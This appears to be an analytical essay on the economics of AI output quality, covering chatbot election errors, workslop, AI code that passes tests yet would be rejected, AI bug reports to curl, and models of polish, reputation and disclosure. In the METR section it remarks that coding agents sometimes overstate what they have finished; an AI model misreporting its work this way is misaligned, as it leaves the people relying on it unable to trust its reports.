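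Just over a third of British adults told the BBC that they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. Users still seem to care about accuracy when they learn of a mistake, since 42% of adults said that errors in an AI summary would make them trust the original news source less.

*AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a nine-country survey in which 38% of people had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. Some people may not think of a chatbot's answer as AI-made news, especially when it names a newspaper.

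### Voting deadlines

Answers about voting rules are the easiest of these to check, because American states publish the rules on official websites. Mistakes can also be impossible to undo. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them might have discovered the error too late to vote.

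That example comes from a study of seven chatbots and AI search tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers asked questions that Google's autocomplete suggests to voters. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

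McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR also tested five chatbots and got four to list candidates to vote for. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed parts of the findings.

Other tests have found very different error rates. States United, which works on American elections, found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025. When it tested them again in January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses. But Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study published in May by the company Forum AI, which found factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections.

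These figures do not form a trend, because the researchers asked different questions and counted errors differently. States United asked a fixed set of routine questions in its second round, mostly about three states, while Forum AI's questions covered politics more widely. Google also improved partly because, during the second round, it replaced many of its written election summaries with lists of links, which contain no deadlines that could be wrong. ChatGPT's improvement is more convincing because it still wrote full answers.

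Answers can also be accurate but incomplete. In States United's second round, ChatGPT left out at least one candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. Every name it gave was a real candidate, so a voter who did not already know who was running could not have noticed the omission.

Readers cannot use fluency or tone to tell a wrong date from a right one, but both may still persuade them. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies political persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that models persuade people because they offer facts or factual claims and are "good clear explainers". Rand himself has uploaded an hour-long video of a school board forum to a model and asked which candidates suited him best. He would have had to watch the video to check the answer, and he presumably used the model largely to avoid watching it.

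In a 2026 poll described by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to verify claims. Someone who verifies a claim with a chatbot is unlikely to verify the chatbot's answer as well. The newsletter's author is one of Forum AI's experts and so has some stake in the subject.

Anyone can look up a deadline, but users may not do so because they do not suspect an error or do not know which website is official. ChatGPT could not identify the user's polling place, so it named a state election website in 88.2% of its answers about where to vote. It named one in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions.

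OpenAI has since addressed the errors more directly. According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), in October 2026 it added voting information from Democracy Works to ChatGPT in the United States. Democracy Works compiles the information with state and local election officials and monitors it for changes. If ChatGPT uses this information reliably, voters will get better answers even if they are no better at judging them. A link to the official page beside every deadline would also let them check the date in one click.

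## Who bears the cost of mediocre AI output at work?

A voter who trusts a wrong deadline loses their own vote, but a worker who accepts AI output often passes it on, and someone else has to deal with its faults. The sender may know that the document is weak. In the earlier inequality, the sender's *w* is low because the faults will take up someone else's time, although the sender might object to receiving such a document.

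Suppose an employee has to summarise a project for a colleague. Writing the summary takes an hour unaided and 30 minutes with AI, but the AI version leaves out things the colleague needs, and the colleague spends two hours finding them. The sender saves 30 minutes, the colleague loses 120 and their employer loses a net 90. A selfish sender would write the summary unaided only if they expected to bear more than a quarter of the colleague's loss, perhaps because the colleague would complain to their manager.

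On these figures, AI drafting can still save the employer time overall. Each draft saves the sender 30 minutes. If a share *x* of drafts are bad, the average draft takes up 120*x* minutes of the colleague's time, so the employer gains as long as *x* is below one in four. With one bad draft in ten, the employer saves 18 minutes per draft. But the sender saves the same 30 minutes whatever *x* is, and so has little reason to find out which drafts are bad.

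### Workslop

BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab call such documents workslop. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* defines this as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Gizmodo's *Workslop* quotes the researchers as saying that it "transfers the effort from creator to receiver".

BetterUp surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in August and September 2025 about workslop, or low-effort AI content at work. Of those surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and 53% admitted sending it at least some of the time. Recipients spent an average of one hour and 56 minutes dealing with each incident. BetterUp put the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees if 4,000 of them are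 affected.

The figures are hard to reconcile. If an affected employee deals with one incident a month, $186 for 1 hour 56 minutes is about $96 an hour, which is high for desk work. Two incidents a month at $48 an hour would be more plausible. But respondents also estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop, so two incidents would mean they received only 13 items a month. Either they were counting only substantial documents, or most workslop takes far less than two hours to deal with.

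The survey relies on what people remembered and suspected, because the researchers did not examine the documents. Some recipients may have blamed AI for a memo that a colleague wrote badly without help. Others may not have reported workslop because they didn't recognize it. People also lost time to poor memos before ChatGPT, and the survey cannot show how much AI has added without a figure for that earlier loss. BetterUp calls its estimate "a floor, not a ceiling" because it omits damaged relationships, but the estimate also omits the time that senders saved.

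BetterUp has a commercial interest in the problem. Futurism reports that Kate Niederhoffer, who wrote up the survey results with colleagues, is a BetterUp vice president, and that the survey was still running when the results came out. The company found less workslop where teams trusted one another and employees felt confident with AI. It adds that neither quality "comes from a better AI tool", and recommends its own platform. A single survey can't show that trust reduces workslop, since people who trust their colleagues may judge their work more kindly.

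Sending low-effort AI work may harm the sender more than they realise. Half of the recipients thought the sender less capable afterwards, 42% thought them less trustworthy, and 32% did not want to work with them again. This harm could outweigh the 30 minutes saved, but only if the sender cares what the recipient thinks and will need them again, which is less likely when the recipient is a stranger.

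### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can check the work itself instead of asking people about it. To change an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and reuse, a contributor sends the proposed change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Automatic tests, which the contributor can run in moments, check that the code gives the right results in chosen cases. Maintainers also need code they can understand and build on for years.

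METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares whether AI-written code passes tests with whether experts would accept it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the tests that human developers had written in 38% of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of the pull requests and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three were poorly documented.

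The researchers guessed that fixing those four would take 26 minutes each, about a third of the 1.3 hours that human developers had spent on average writing their own versions. The flawed code could therefore save time for a maintainer who wanted the change and would otherwise have written it. But a maintainer who gets the same code from a stranger, for a change that was not a priority, loses the 26 minutes and the time spent reviewing it.

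METR's own staff made those judgements, and they knew that an AI had written the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR paid four maintainers from three projects to review 296 pull requests by five AI models, without telling them who had written the code. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

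Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that passed the tests. Some of it was just verbose or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the project or failed to fix the reported problem.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise after feedback. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that tests written for one fix can fail a different fix that works. METR looked for this problem and found it in one of 27 issues. A sender who skips the tests and trusts the agent's own report has even weaker evidence, because agents sometimes overstate what they have finished.

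### Bug reports to curl

The maintainers in METR's study were paid to review AI code, but most maintainers have to deal with whatever arrives. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026). The project used to pay people for finding security flaws, and in 2025 many began sending AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg's talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examines one report, which cited a function that was not in the code and described a crash that never happened.

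People who reported a vulnerability to curl got paid if they were right and lost only a few minutes if they were wrong. Seven experienced maintainers received the reports. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), Stenberg explains that assessing a report could take hours to several days and usually involved more than one maintainer.

Stenberg tried to make senders more careful. According to LWN, he added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning senders failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming deterred only some of them. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

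The reports then got much better, and the maintainers' workload grew. Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April, 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI, and many more described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. People who work on Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they had seen the same change. For several days in October, curl received about ten reports a day.

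In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg describes these reports as typically accurate but far too long, and he does not call them slop. The maintainers cannot ignore them, because some describe real dangers to curl's users. Good reports also take longer to handle than fabricated ones, which an expert can often dismiss quickly. Better models can therefore make each report more useful while giving the recipients more work.

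In his talk, Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to assess them, which would cost $128,000. Each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and would cost about $36 to assess.

In November 2026, curl received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email from Anthropic, whose free scanning service it had joined. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was backwards, because the recommended change would have created the reported flaw. The 41 real problems were mostly theoretical ones that no user had run into, though a specialist might be pleased to have found that many in 45 attempts. A human usually had to write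 the fix, and eleven were still waiting about two weeks later. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

In October, before that email arrived, the project had taken steps to share the work and slow senders down. Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that reports of less serious flaws would become public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Contributors can also have only two pull requests open at a time, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October 2026. The limit means that someone who sends a poor submission has to sort it out before sending many more. Stenberg suspects that some contributors do not understand the changes their agents have made.

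### When a good application stops being a signal

A detailed bug report used to take skill and time to write, so maintainers could infer that its author knew the code. Employers drew similar conclusions from job applications. Economists call this signalling, after a 1973 paper by Michael Spence. A signal works when able people can produce it with less effort than others, so that only able people find it worthwhile. If AI makes it easy for everyone to produce, readers learn little from it.

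Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap* using data from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal, similar to a cover letter. They examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the job. Proposals that workers had copied from their own earlier ones lost most of their marks.

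Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. Employers seem to have known this, since a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. The last two rows of the table give these equivalent price cuts.

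| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value of a better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Value of a better reputation on the site | $28 | $46 |

The later figures for scores and values cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when Freelancer.com already had its own AI writing tool. Among proposals written with that tool, those that took the least time tended to score highest. Scores also stopped predicting whether the worker would do the job well. Employers appear to have relied more on reputation, which is bad for newcomers. In the later period, 84% of applicants had never been hired on the site.

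Galdin and Silbert estimated workers' ability from the earlier data and simulated the same market without proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge a little more, and they could no longer show why they were worth it. Average pay fell by 5%. Employers were slightly better off because lower pay more than made up for weaker hires. The main losers were therefore the good applicants, although they saved the minute and a half or so it had taken to write each proposal.

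The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far. It removes the signal completely, whereas employers still valued a better proposal more than half as much as before. It also leaves out other effects of AI, such as helping weaker programmers do better work once hired. A company filling a permanent post can also interview or test candidates, which is rarely worth the trouble for a $100 job.

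An able applicant cannot solve the problem alone by writing every proposal without AI, because the employer cannot reliably tell that they did.

### AI work that experts prefer

People remember the AI documents that wasted their time and may never notice the good ones. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, avoided this bias by testing AI on tasks chosen in advance. The researchers asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. A task might require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document, and took an expert seven hours on average.

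For 220 of the GDPval tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared AI work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026 the figure was 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. Newer models may do better, but EconoTimes noted in October 2026 that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

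The expert graders knew the work and had time to check it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for these results. Appearance may still have helped, since Claude Opus 4.1 won overall and did especially well on formatting and slide layout, although GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and some may have recognised a model by its style.

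High scores on GDPval are compatible with a lot of workslop. Its tasks come with complete instructions and all the necessary files, and the models did worse when the researchers gave them less context. In an office, the sender has to supply that context, and someone who types one line and forwards the result is using the same model much less well. The workslop survey also dates from the summer of 2025, when the best models lost to professionals more often than not.

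Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time experts could save by trying the model first. In the simplest version, an expert spends *r* hours reviewing the AI's work and, if it isn't satisfactory, does the whole task in *T* hours. If *p* is the chance that it is satisfactory, the expected time is

*r* + (1 − *p*)*T*,

which is less than *T* whenever *p* is greater than *r*/*T*. With a seven-hour task and a one-hour review, the model only has to succeed more than one time in seven. If its success rate were the same as GPT-5.5's rate of wins and ties, the expert would need about 2.1 hours on average instead of seven. This is a rough guide, because a document can beat a colleague's and still not be good enough.

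The saving depends on the expert reviewing the output. An employee who skips the review finishes even sooner, but the recipient then has to spend the hour checking the work or risk using something that is wrong. More of the output will be wrong when the work is harder. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models on demanding tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law, and the best model scored 12%.

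### When the alternative is no work at all

Experts usually compare AI work with what they would have produced, but many people who use AI were never going to hire an expert. A shop owner who gets an email in a language they can't read is better off with a rough translation than with none, as long as they don't sign a contract based on it.

The same is true of some software. METR points out that both projects in its 2025 study were large and mature, with hundreds of contributors, and that many programs do not need such thorough testing and documentation. Someone who wants to rename a thousand files once can use code that a maintainer would reject, because nobody will have to build on it and the person who accepts it will bear the consequences if it fails.

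"Better than nothing" is a weaker defense of mediocre work when the work is sent to other people. Curl's users are safer because AI tools found flaws that the maintainers had missed. But the maintainers could have spent the time they gave to handling reports on improving curl or resting. In a May 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever before and that his wife had, for the first time, "voiced concerns about my work hours".

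## When does it pay a company to be better than its users can tell?

Curl's maintainers can tell a good bug report from a bad one, but many people who buy or use AI output lack that kind of skill. A company that serves them has to decide how much to spend on quality they may never notice.

### A model of polish and quality

Suppose a firm chooses two features of its AI product. Polish, *a*, is whatever users see at once, such as fluent prose and tidy formatting. Actual quality, *q*, is harder to see, and includes such things as whether the references exist. Users give actual quality a weight of *w* relative to polish, and notice a share *θ* of it. The firm earns *p* for each unit of value that users perceive, and each extra unit of polish or quality costs it more than the last. Its profit is

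*p*(*a* + *wθq*) − *a*²/2 − *q*²/2.

A little more polish brings in *p* per unit and costs *a*, so the firm adds polish until the two are equal. A little more quality brings in *wθp* per unit and costs *q*. The most profitable choice is therefore

*a* = *p* and *q* = *wθp*.

This model is only an illustration with made-up numbers, but it shows a problem with sales data. With *p* set to 10, we can compare users who care fully about quality but notice only a fifth of it with users who notice all of it but care a fifth as much.

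| | Users who miss faults (*w* = 1, *θ* = 0.2) | Users who care little (*w* = 0.2, *θ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Polish | 10 | 10 |
| Actual quality | 2 | 2 |
| Profit | 52 | 52 |
| Actual quality if users noticed everything | 10 | 2 |

The firm sells the same product and makes the same profit in both cases, so no one can tell from its sales whether its users are ignorant or indifferent. Information helps only the ignorant ones. If they noticed everything, the firm would raise quality from 2 to 10. The extra 8 units would be worth 80 to them, at 10 each, and would add 48 to the firm's costs. The indifferent users already notice everything, and raising quality above 2 would cost more than it was worth to them.

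In the earlier inequality, *d* is the actual difference in quality multiplied by *θ*. A company could estimate *θ* by marking the errors in its answers for a random group of users and checking whether they used the product less. Outsiders would learn the result only if the company published it.

### When polish competes with quality

The firm in this model can add polish without making quality harder to supply. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who must divide their attention between tasks. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward only the part of a job that is easy to measure.

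The same conflict can arise inside an AI company if the staff or computing power that goes into polish is no longer available for accuracy. Suppose this adds *kaq* to the firm's costs, where *k* is between 0 and 1. The best choice of quality is then

*q* = *p*(*wθ* − *k*)/(1 − *k*²),

or zero if *k* is at least as large as *wθ*. For the users who miss four-fifths of quality, even a mild conflict is enough to remove the rest.

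| Conflict between polish and quality (*k*) | Polish | Actual quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0 |

Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding competing tasks less. If the firm earned only half as much for polish and *k* were 0.1, it would raise quality from 1.0 to 1.5, although users would notice no more of it than before. An employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. For example, a consulting firm could have one team write its reports and another check the references, without ever judging the checkers on how the reports look.

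Polishing a piece of work can improve its quality. A writer who sets out an argument clearly may notice a gap in it, and a tidy list of references is easier to check. In those cases *k* is negative, and rewarding polish also raises quality somewhat.

### What users assume about quality they cannot see

So far, users have given no credit for quality they do not notice. Real users assume some level *g* for it, so the quality they perceive is *θq* + (1 − *θ*)*g*. A single firm does not affect *g*, so it still supplies a quality of 2 to users who care fully about quality but notice only a fifth of it. But the assumption greatly affects whether the firm wants users to learn more.

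| Quality that users assume | Profit while they notice a fifth | Profit if they notice everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 100 |
| 2 (correct) | 68 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 132 | 100 |

A firm whose users underestimate its product's quality, or judge it correctly, would profit from letting them see that quality, because it could then earn more by improving the product. A firm whose users overestimate the quality would lose money by letting them see it. The medical experiment described earlier suggests that some AI users overestimate quality, since lay people thought 87% of the low-accuracy answers were valid.

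Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considers buyers who cannot judge an individual product but know the average quality. In his example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But if the price is 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on sale is then worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. At any lower price, owners of the better remaining cars also withdraw them, so the average car on sale is still worth only three-quarters of its price to a buyer. Nobody buys a car, although with full information each sale would create an average gain of 0.5.

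AI markets could unravel in a similar way if users learned the average quality but could not identify the good products. Akerlof notes that the benefits of a good product then go mostly to the whole group of sellers. An author who uses AI carefully makes readers slightly less suspicious of all AI books but gets only a small part of the benefit. People give lower ratings to fiction labeled as AI, which may be an early sign of this. But AI has not driven human authors off Amazon, where shoppers get no label. Users who trust bad answers also will not leave the market because of them.

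### Which customers the company is trying to keep

A company may supply too little quality even when every user can see it. Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, attributes this to the fact that prices don't show how much quality is worth to customers who would have bought anyway. A monopolist that charges everyone the same price instead chooses quality based on its marginal customers, those close to leaving.

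Suppose a chatbot has 100 subscribers who pay $20 a month. The 60 casual users value it at $20 a month, and the 40 professionals value it at $25. A more accurate version would be worth $1 more to each casual user and $10 more to each professional, or $460 in all, and would cost the company $300 a month. To keep all its subscribers, the company could raise the price by only $1, which would bring in $100. Charging $35 and keeping only the professionals would cut its revenue from $2,000 to $1,400. So the company does not make the improvement.

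The company would make the more accurate version if it could sell both versions. It could keep the old one at $20 and charge $30 for the accurate one, which would leave the professionals no worse off than before and raise revenue by $400. The casual users would still get the less accurate version, even if giving them the better one cost the company nothing.

*Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) analyses products such as software, where a seller can copy its best version for free and make worse versions by removing features. In the model, a monopolist makes its best version worse than it should be and deliberately degrades it further for some buyers. Banning the degraded versions gives more buyers the best version, but the monopolist then makes that version even worse.

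Competition does not solve the problem in this model, because firms must invest in quality before they set prices. A price war then drives the price of the second-best product to zero, so the firm that makes it loses its investment. This risk makes firms invest less, although more buyers get the best version available.

AI fits these assumptions only partly. Larger models cost more to run for every answer, so a free version may be worse simply because the company is saving money. Dall'Ara and Sartori also assume that buyers know how good each version is. If the marginal customers are experts, such as programmers who switch easily between coding models, Spence's argument is a reason to expect high quality.

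### When reputation is enough

Customers who find out that a company has let them down can stop buying from it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask when that threat keeps a company honest. They make the threat as strong as possible by assuming that if a firm cheats one customer, all the others hear about it and never buy high-quality products from it again. Even so, a firm will cheat if competition has pushed its price down to its costs, because it then has no future profit to lose. Customers realise this and refuse to pay for high quality, so nobody supplies it.

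Klein and Leffler conclude that a promise of quality is believable only if customers pay a premium. The firm keeps its promise if the premium, over all future sales, is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. With an interest rate of 5% a year, it stays honest as long as the profit from a year of cheating would be less than 21 times the profit from an honest year.

Their assumption that everyone learns of the cheating is generous to reputation. To relax it, let *m* be the monthly profit from an honest service to one customer, *r* the monthly interest rate and *c* what the firm saves each month by secretly cutting quality. If the customer has a chance *f* of finding out each month, and then leaves for good, honesty is worth *m*/*r* and cheating is worth (*m* + *c*)/(*r* + *f*). Honesty pays when

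*m* ≥ *rc*/*f*.

Suppose cutting quality saves $2 a month and the interest rate is 1% a month.

| Chance that the customer finds out each month | Monthly profit needed to keep the firm honest |
|---|---|
| 100% | $0.02 |
| 10% | $0.20 |
| 1% | $2 |
| 0.1% | $20 |

Reputation works well for experience goods, whose faults customers discover by using them. A company that sells a coding tool risks losing its customers if the code keeps crashing. For credence goods, such as much legal advice, *f* may be so small that a company charging $20 for a subscription could not earn enough to make honesty profitable. The incentive is also weaker when customers are likely to leave soon for a newer model, because the company has less future profit to protect.

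Reputation also works only if customers can recognize a firm that has cheated them. Klein and Leffler assume that such a firm cannot start again under a new name. But someone who publishes AI books can adopt a new pen name, and the people whom the curl project banned for fabricated bug reports could open new accounts.

### Developers and deployers

These arguments for improving quality apply more strongly to developers, who train the models, than to many deployers, who show the output to others. Developers sell under their own names to repeat customers. Some of those customers are experts who can compare several models on their own work before choosing one.

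Developers can also spread the cost of quality over more output than deployers can. If a developer spends $10 million making a model more accurate and the model then produces a billion answers, the improvement costs one cent per answer. A deployer who pays an expert $60 to check a report improves only that report, and the checking uses up the labour the deployer hoped to save.

A deployer who sells only once to each customer has little future business to lose. That describes the author of a single AI novel better than it does a hospital or a large consulting firm. Deloitte wants more government contracts, so the false references in its Australian report could cost it far more in lost business than the part of the fee it refunded. But it faced that risk only because an outsider noticed the false references.

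AI developers' expert customers do not always protect the public, because some of them sell to people who cannot judge the product. Suppose a publisher can tell that one model writes more accurate health books and another writes more readable ones. If its readers notice only readability, the publisher may choose the second model. A developer then earns no more from accuracy than if it sold directly to the readers.

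Developers' own users differ just as much. If a company offers a free chatbot and a coding service, its chatbot users may never check an answer, while its coding users have software that stops working when an answer is wrong. The company can profit from making its code reliable while leaving its medical answers merely plausible, unless the work that improves the code also improves the medical answers.

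### Reasons to expect better quality anyway

When a company sells the same product to everyone, skilled customers help the rest. If a quarter of users in the first model notice everything and the others notice a fifth, the average *θ* is 0.4 and the firm doubles quality from 2 to 4 for everyone. This protection is weaker when the company can sell experts a separate version, or when their expertise is in a different subject from the one other users need help with. For example, programmers who reject bad code don't make the advice given to tenants more accurate.

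There is particular reason for optimism about code because its owners usually bear the cost of its faults. A company that maintains its software for years will find that badly organised code is expensive to change, even if it passed every test at first. The company therefore has a reason to pay for better code, and developers have a reason to supply it.

The owner may not learn this for months, though, and may not be able to trace the cost to a particular model. A contractor who delivers the software and leaves will not pay that cost. Cheap coding agents could also make it easier to rewrite a program than to maintain it. Messy code would then do less harm, and an expert's objection that it is hard to maintain would matter less.

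Quality may also improve because it gets cheaper to produce. If the cost of quality in the model halves, from *q*²/2 to *q*²/4, the firm doubles quality from 2 to 4, even though the share of it that users notice hasn't changed. Users are better off, but the quality worth supplying, which is what they would get if they noticed everything, also doubles, from 10 to 20. The gap between the two therefore grows from 8 to 16.

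That gap can't grow forever on tasks where quality has an upper limit. A list of references can't be better than completely correct, so if improvements were cheap enough, even unobservant users would eventually get correct lists. Models' results against professionals on OpenAI's tasks have risen sharply, which shows that large improvements are possible. The gap may stay wide for longer on tasks with no obvious limit, such as strategic advice.

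### Labels that help people choose

In theory, companies with good products will tell users so without a law requiring it. If a company can prove its quality for free, the best one does so, and buyers then assume that the others are worse. The best of the others then has a reason to prove its quality too, and so on until only the worst is silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this often fails in practice, because sellers publish favourable facts and bury or complicate the rest. An AI company, for example, can advertise the tests on which its model did well.

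Compulsory disclosure has a better record in some other markets. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, their practices improved and customers moved to cleaner ones. Public report cards for healthcare providers also changed behaviour, but partly for the worse, because they led providers to select which patients they treated. A grade for AI systems could similarly lead companies to make their products avoid hard questions.

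Erlei and colleagues then tested labels on simulated AI systems whose quality was hidden. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") only 15%. Participants earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, for each right answer, and learned after each decision whether it was right.

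Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The table's middle columns follow from the experiment's design, and the last column gives the measured effect of showing the scores.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a system picked from those with high scores | Extra coins earned per ten decisions |
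|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (not significant) |

When six of the AI systems were lemons, relying on one chosen at random was worse than deciding alone, but relying on one with a high score was better. The scores led to nearly one more right answer per ten decisions. When nine were lemons, so were three of the four systems with high scores, and the sensible choice was to ignore every system. Participants who saw names or scores still let the AI make about a third of their decisions.

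The scores did not significantly change how often people used AI, but they helped people pick better systems when they did. Those who saw only names learned little about how common lemons were, despite getting feedback 30 times, which casts some doubt on the idea that experience will teach users when to trust AI.

Another 30 participants had nine low-quality AI systems and one good one available, but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty. For every ten questions, they got about three more right than people who saw only the systems' names. Yet they handed only 58% of their decisions to an AI system, and so gave up about 18% of the coins they could have expected from always using the good one. They may have overrated their own judgement or wanted to stay in control.

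Real AI products differ from the systems in this experiment. A system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 15% of the time is worse than a coin toss, whereas a poor chatbot may be right often enough to seem reliable. Customers can also learn to trust or avoid a brand, but the researchers replaced the ten systems after every decision, so nobody could learn which ones to trust. In other ways, choosing was easier than in real life, because the scores were honest and the feedback was immediate. Because the quality of the systems was fixed, the experiment shows that labels can help buyers choose, but not that they lead sellers to improve.

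### Certificates, guarantees and liability

A certificate is more believable than a company's own claim if the certifier has a reputation to protect. Akerlof lists licences for doctors and lawyers among the institutions that help buyers who cannot judge quality. An independent body could similarly test a medical chatbot on questions its developer had not seen. Patients would then only need to know which certificate to trust, instead of judging each answer themselves.

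Certificates may benefit sellers more than buyers, because a seller can charge more once a certifier has told buyers that its product is better. *Information Provision Under Vertical Differentiation*, a theoretical paper on certifiers, rankings and ratings, therefore treats who gains as an open question. But in the model of polish and quality, the larger benefit comes from the improvements firms make once users can reward them, and certifying products already on sale doesn't guarantee such improvements.

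A guarantee or legal liability can improve quality even if buyers never learn to see it. Suppose a firm must compensate users for a share *ℓ* of the value that they lose through faults they could not see. It then chooses

*q* = *wp*[*θ* + *ℓ*(1 − *θ*)].

If users notice a fifth of quality, *q* would rise from 2 to 6 if the firm compensated them for half of the hidden loss. The firm would then bear more of the risk, so it would have a reason to fix faults that would never have lost it a sale.

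Even with liability, someone has to discover the fault and prove it. That is feasible for a false reference or a wrong voting deadline, but harder for legal advice that led a tenant to accept a poor settlement. Klein and Leffler give the taste of a hamburger as an example of a quality that a court would struggle to enforce, and a court would have the same difficulty with a dull AI novel. Liability could also make companies refuse useful requests, much as grading healthcare providers can make them choose their patients.

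### Platforms and information pollution

On social media, the company that decides what users see is often neither the developer nor the person who posted the content. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) models such a market as a three-stage game. A platform first decides how strongly to promote high- and low-quality content and how much low-quality content to remove. Producers then decide what to make. Finally, users see an unreliable sign of each item's quality and decide whether checking it is worth the effort.

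The central assumption is that AI can replace skilled workers in making low-quality content but can only assist them in making high-quality content. As AI gets cheaper, producers of low-quality content spend a larger share of their budget on it, while producers of high-quality content spend a smaller share. If AI makes up 90% of costs for low-quality producers and 10% for high-quality producers, a 10% fall in its price cuts their total costs by about 9% and 1% respectively.

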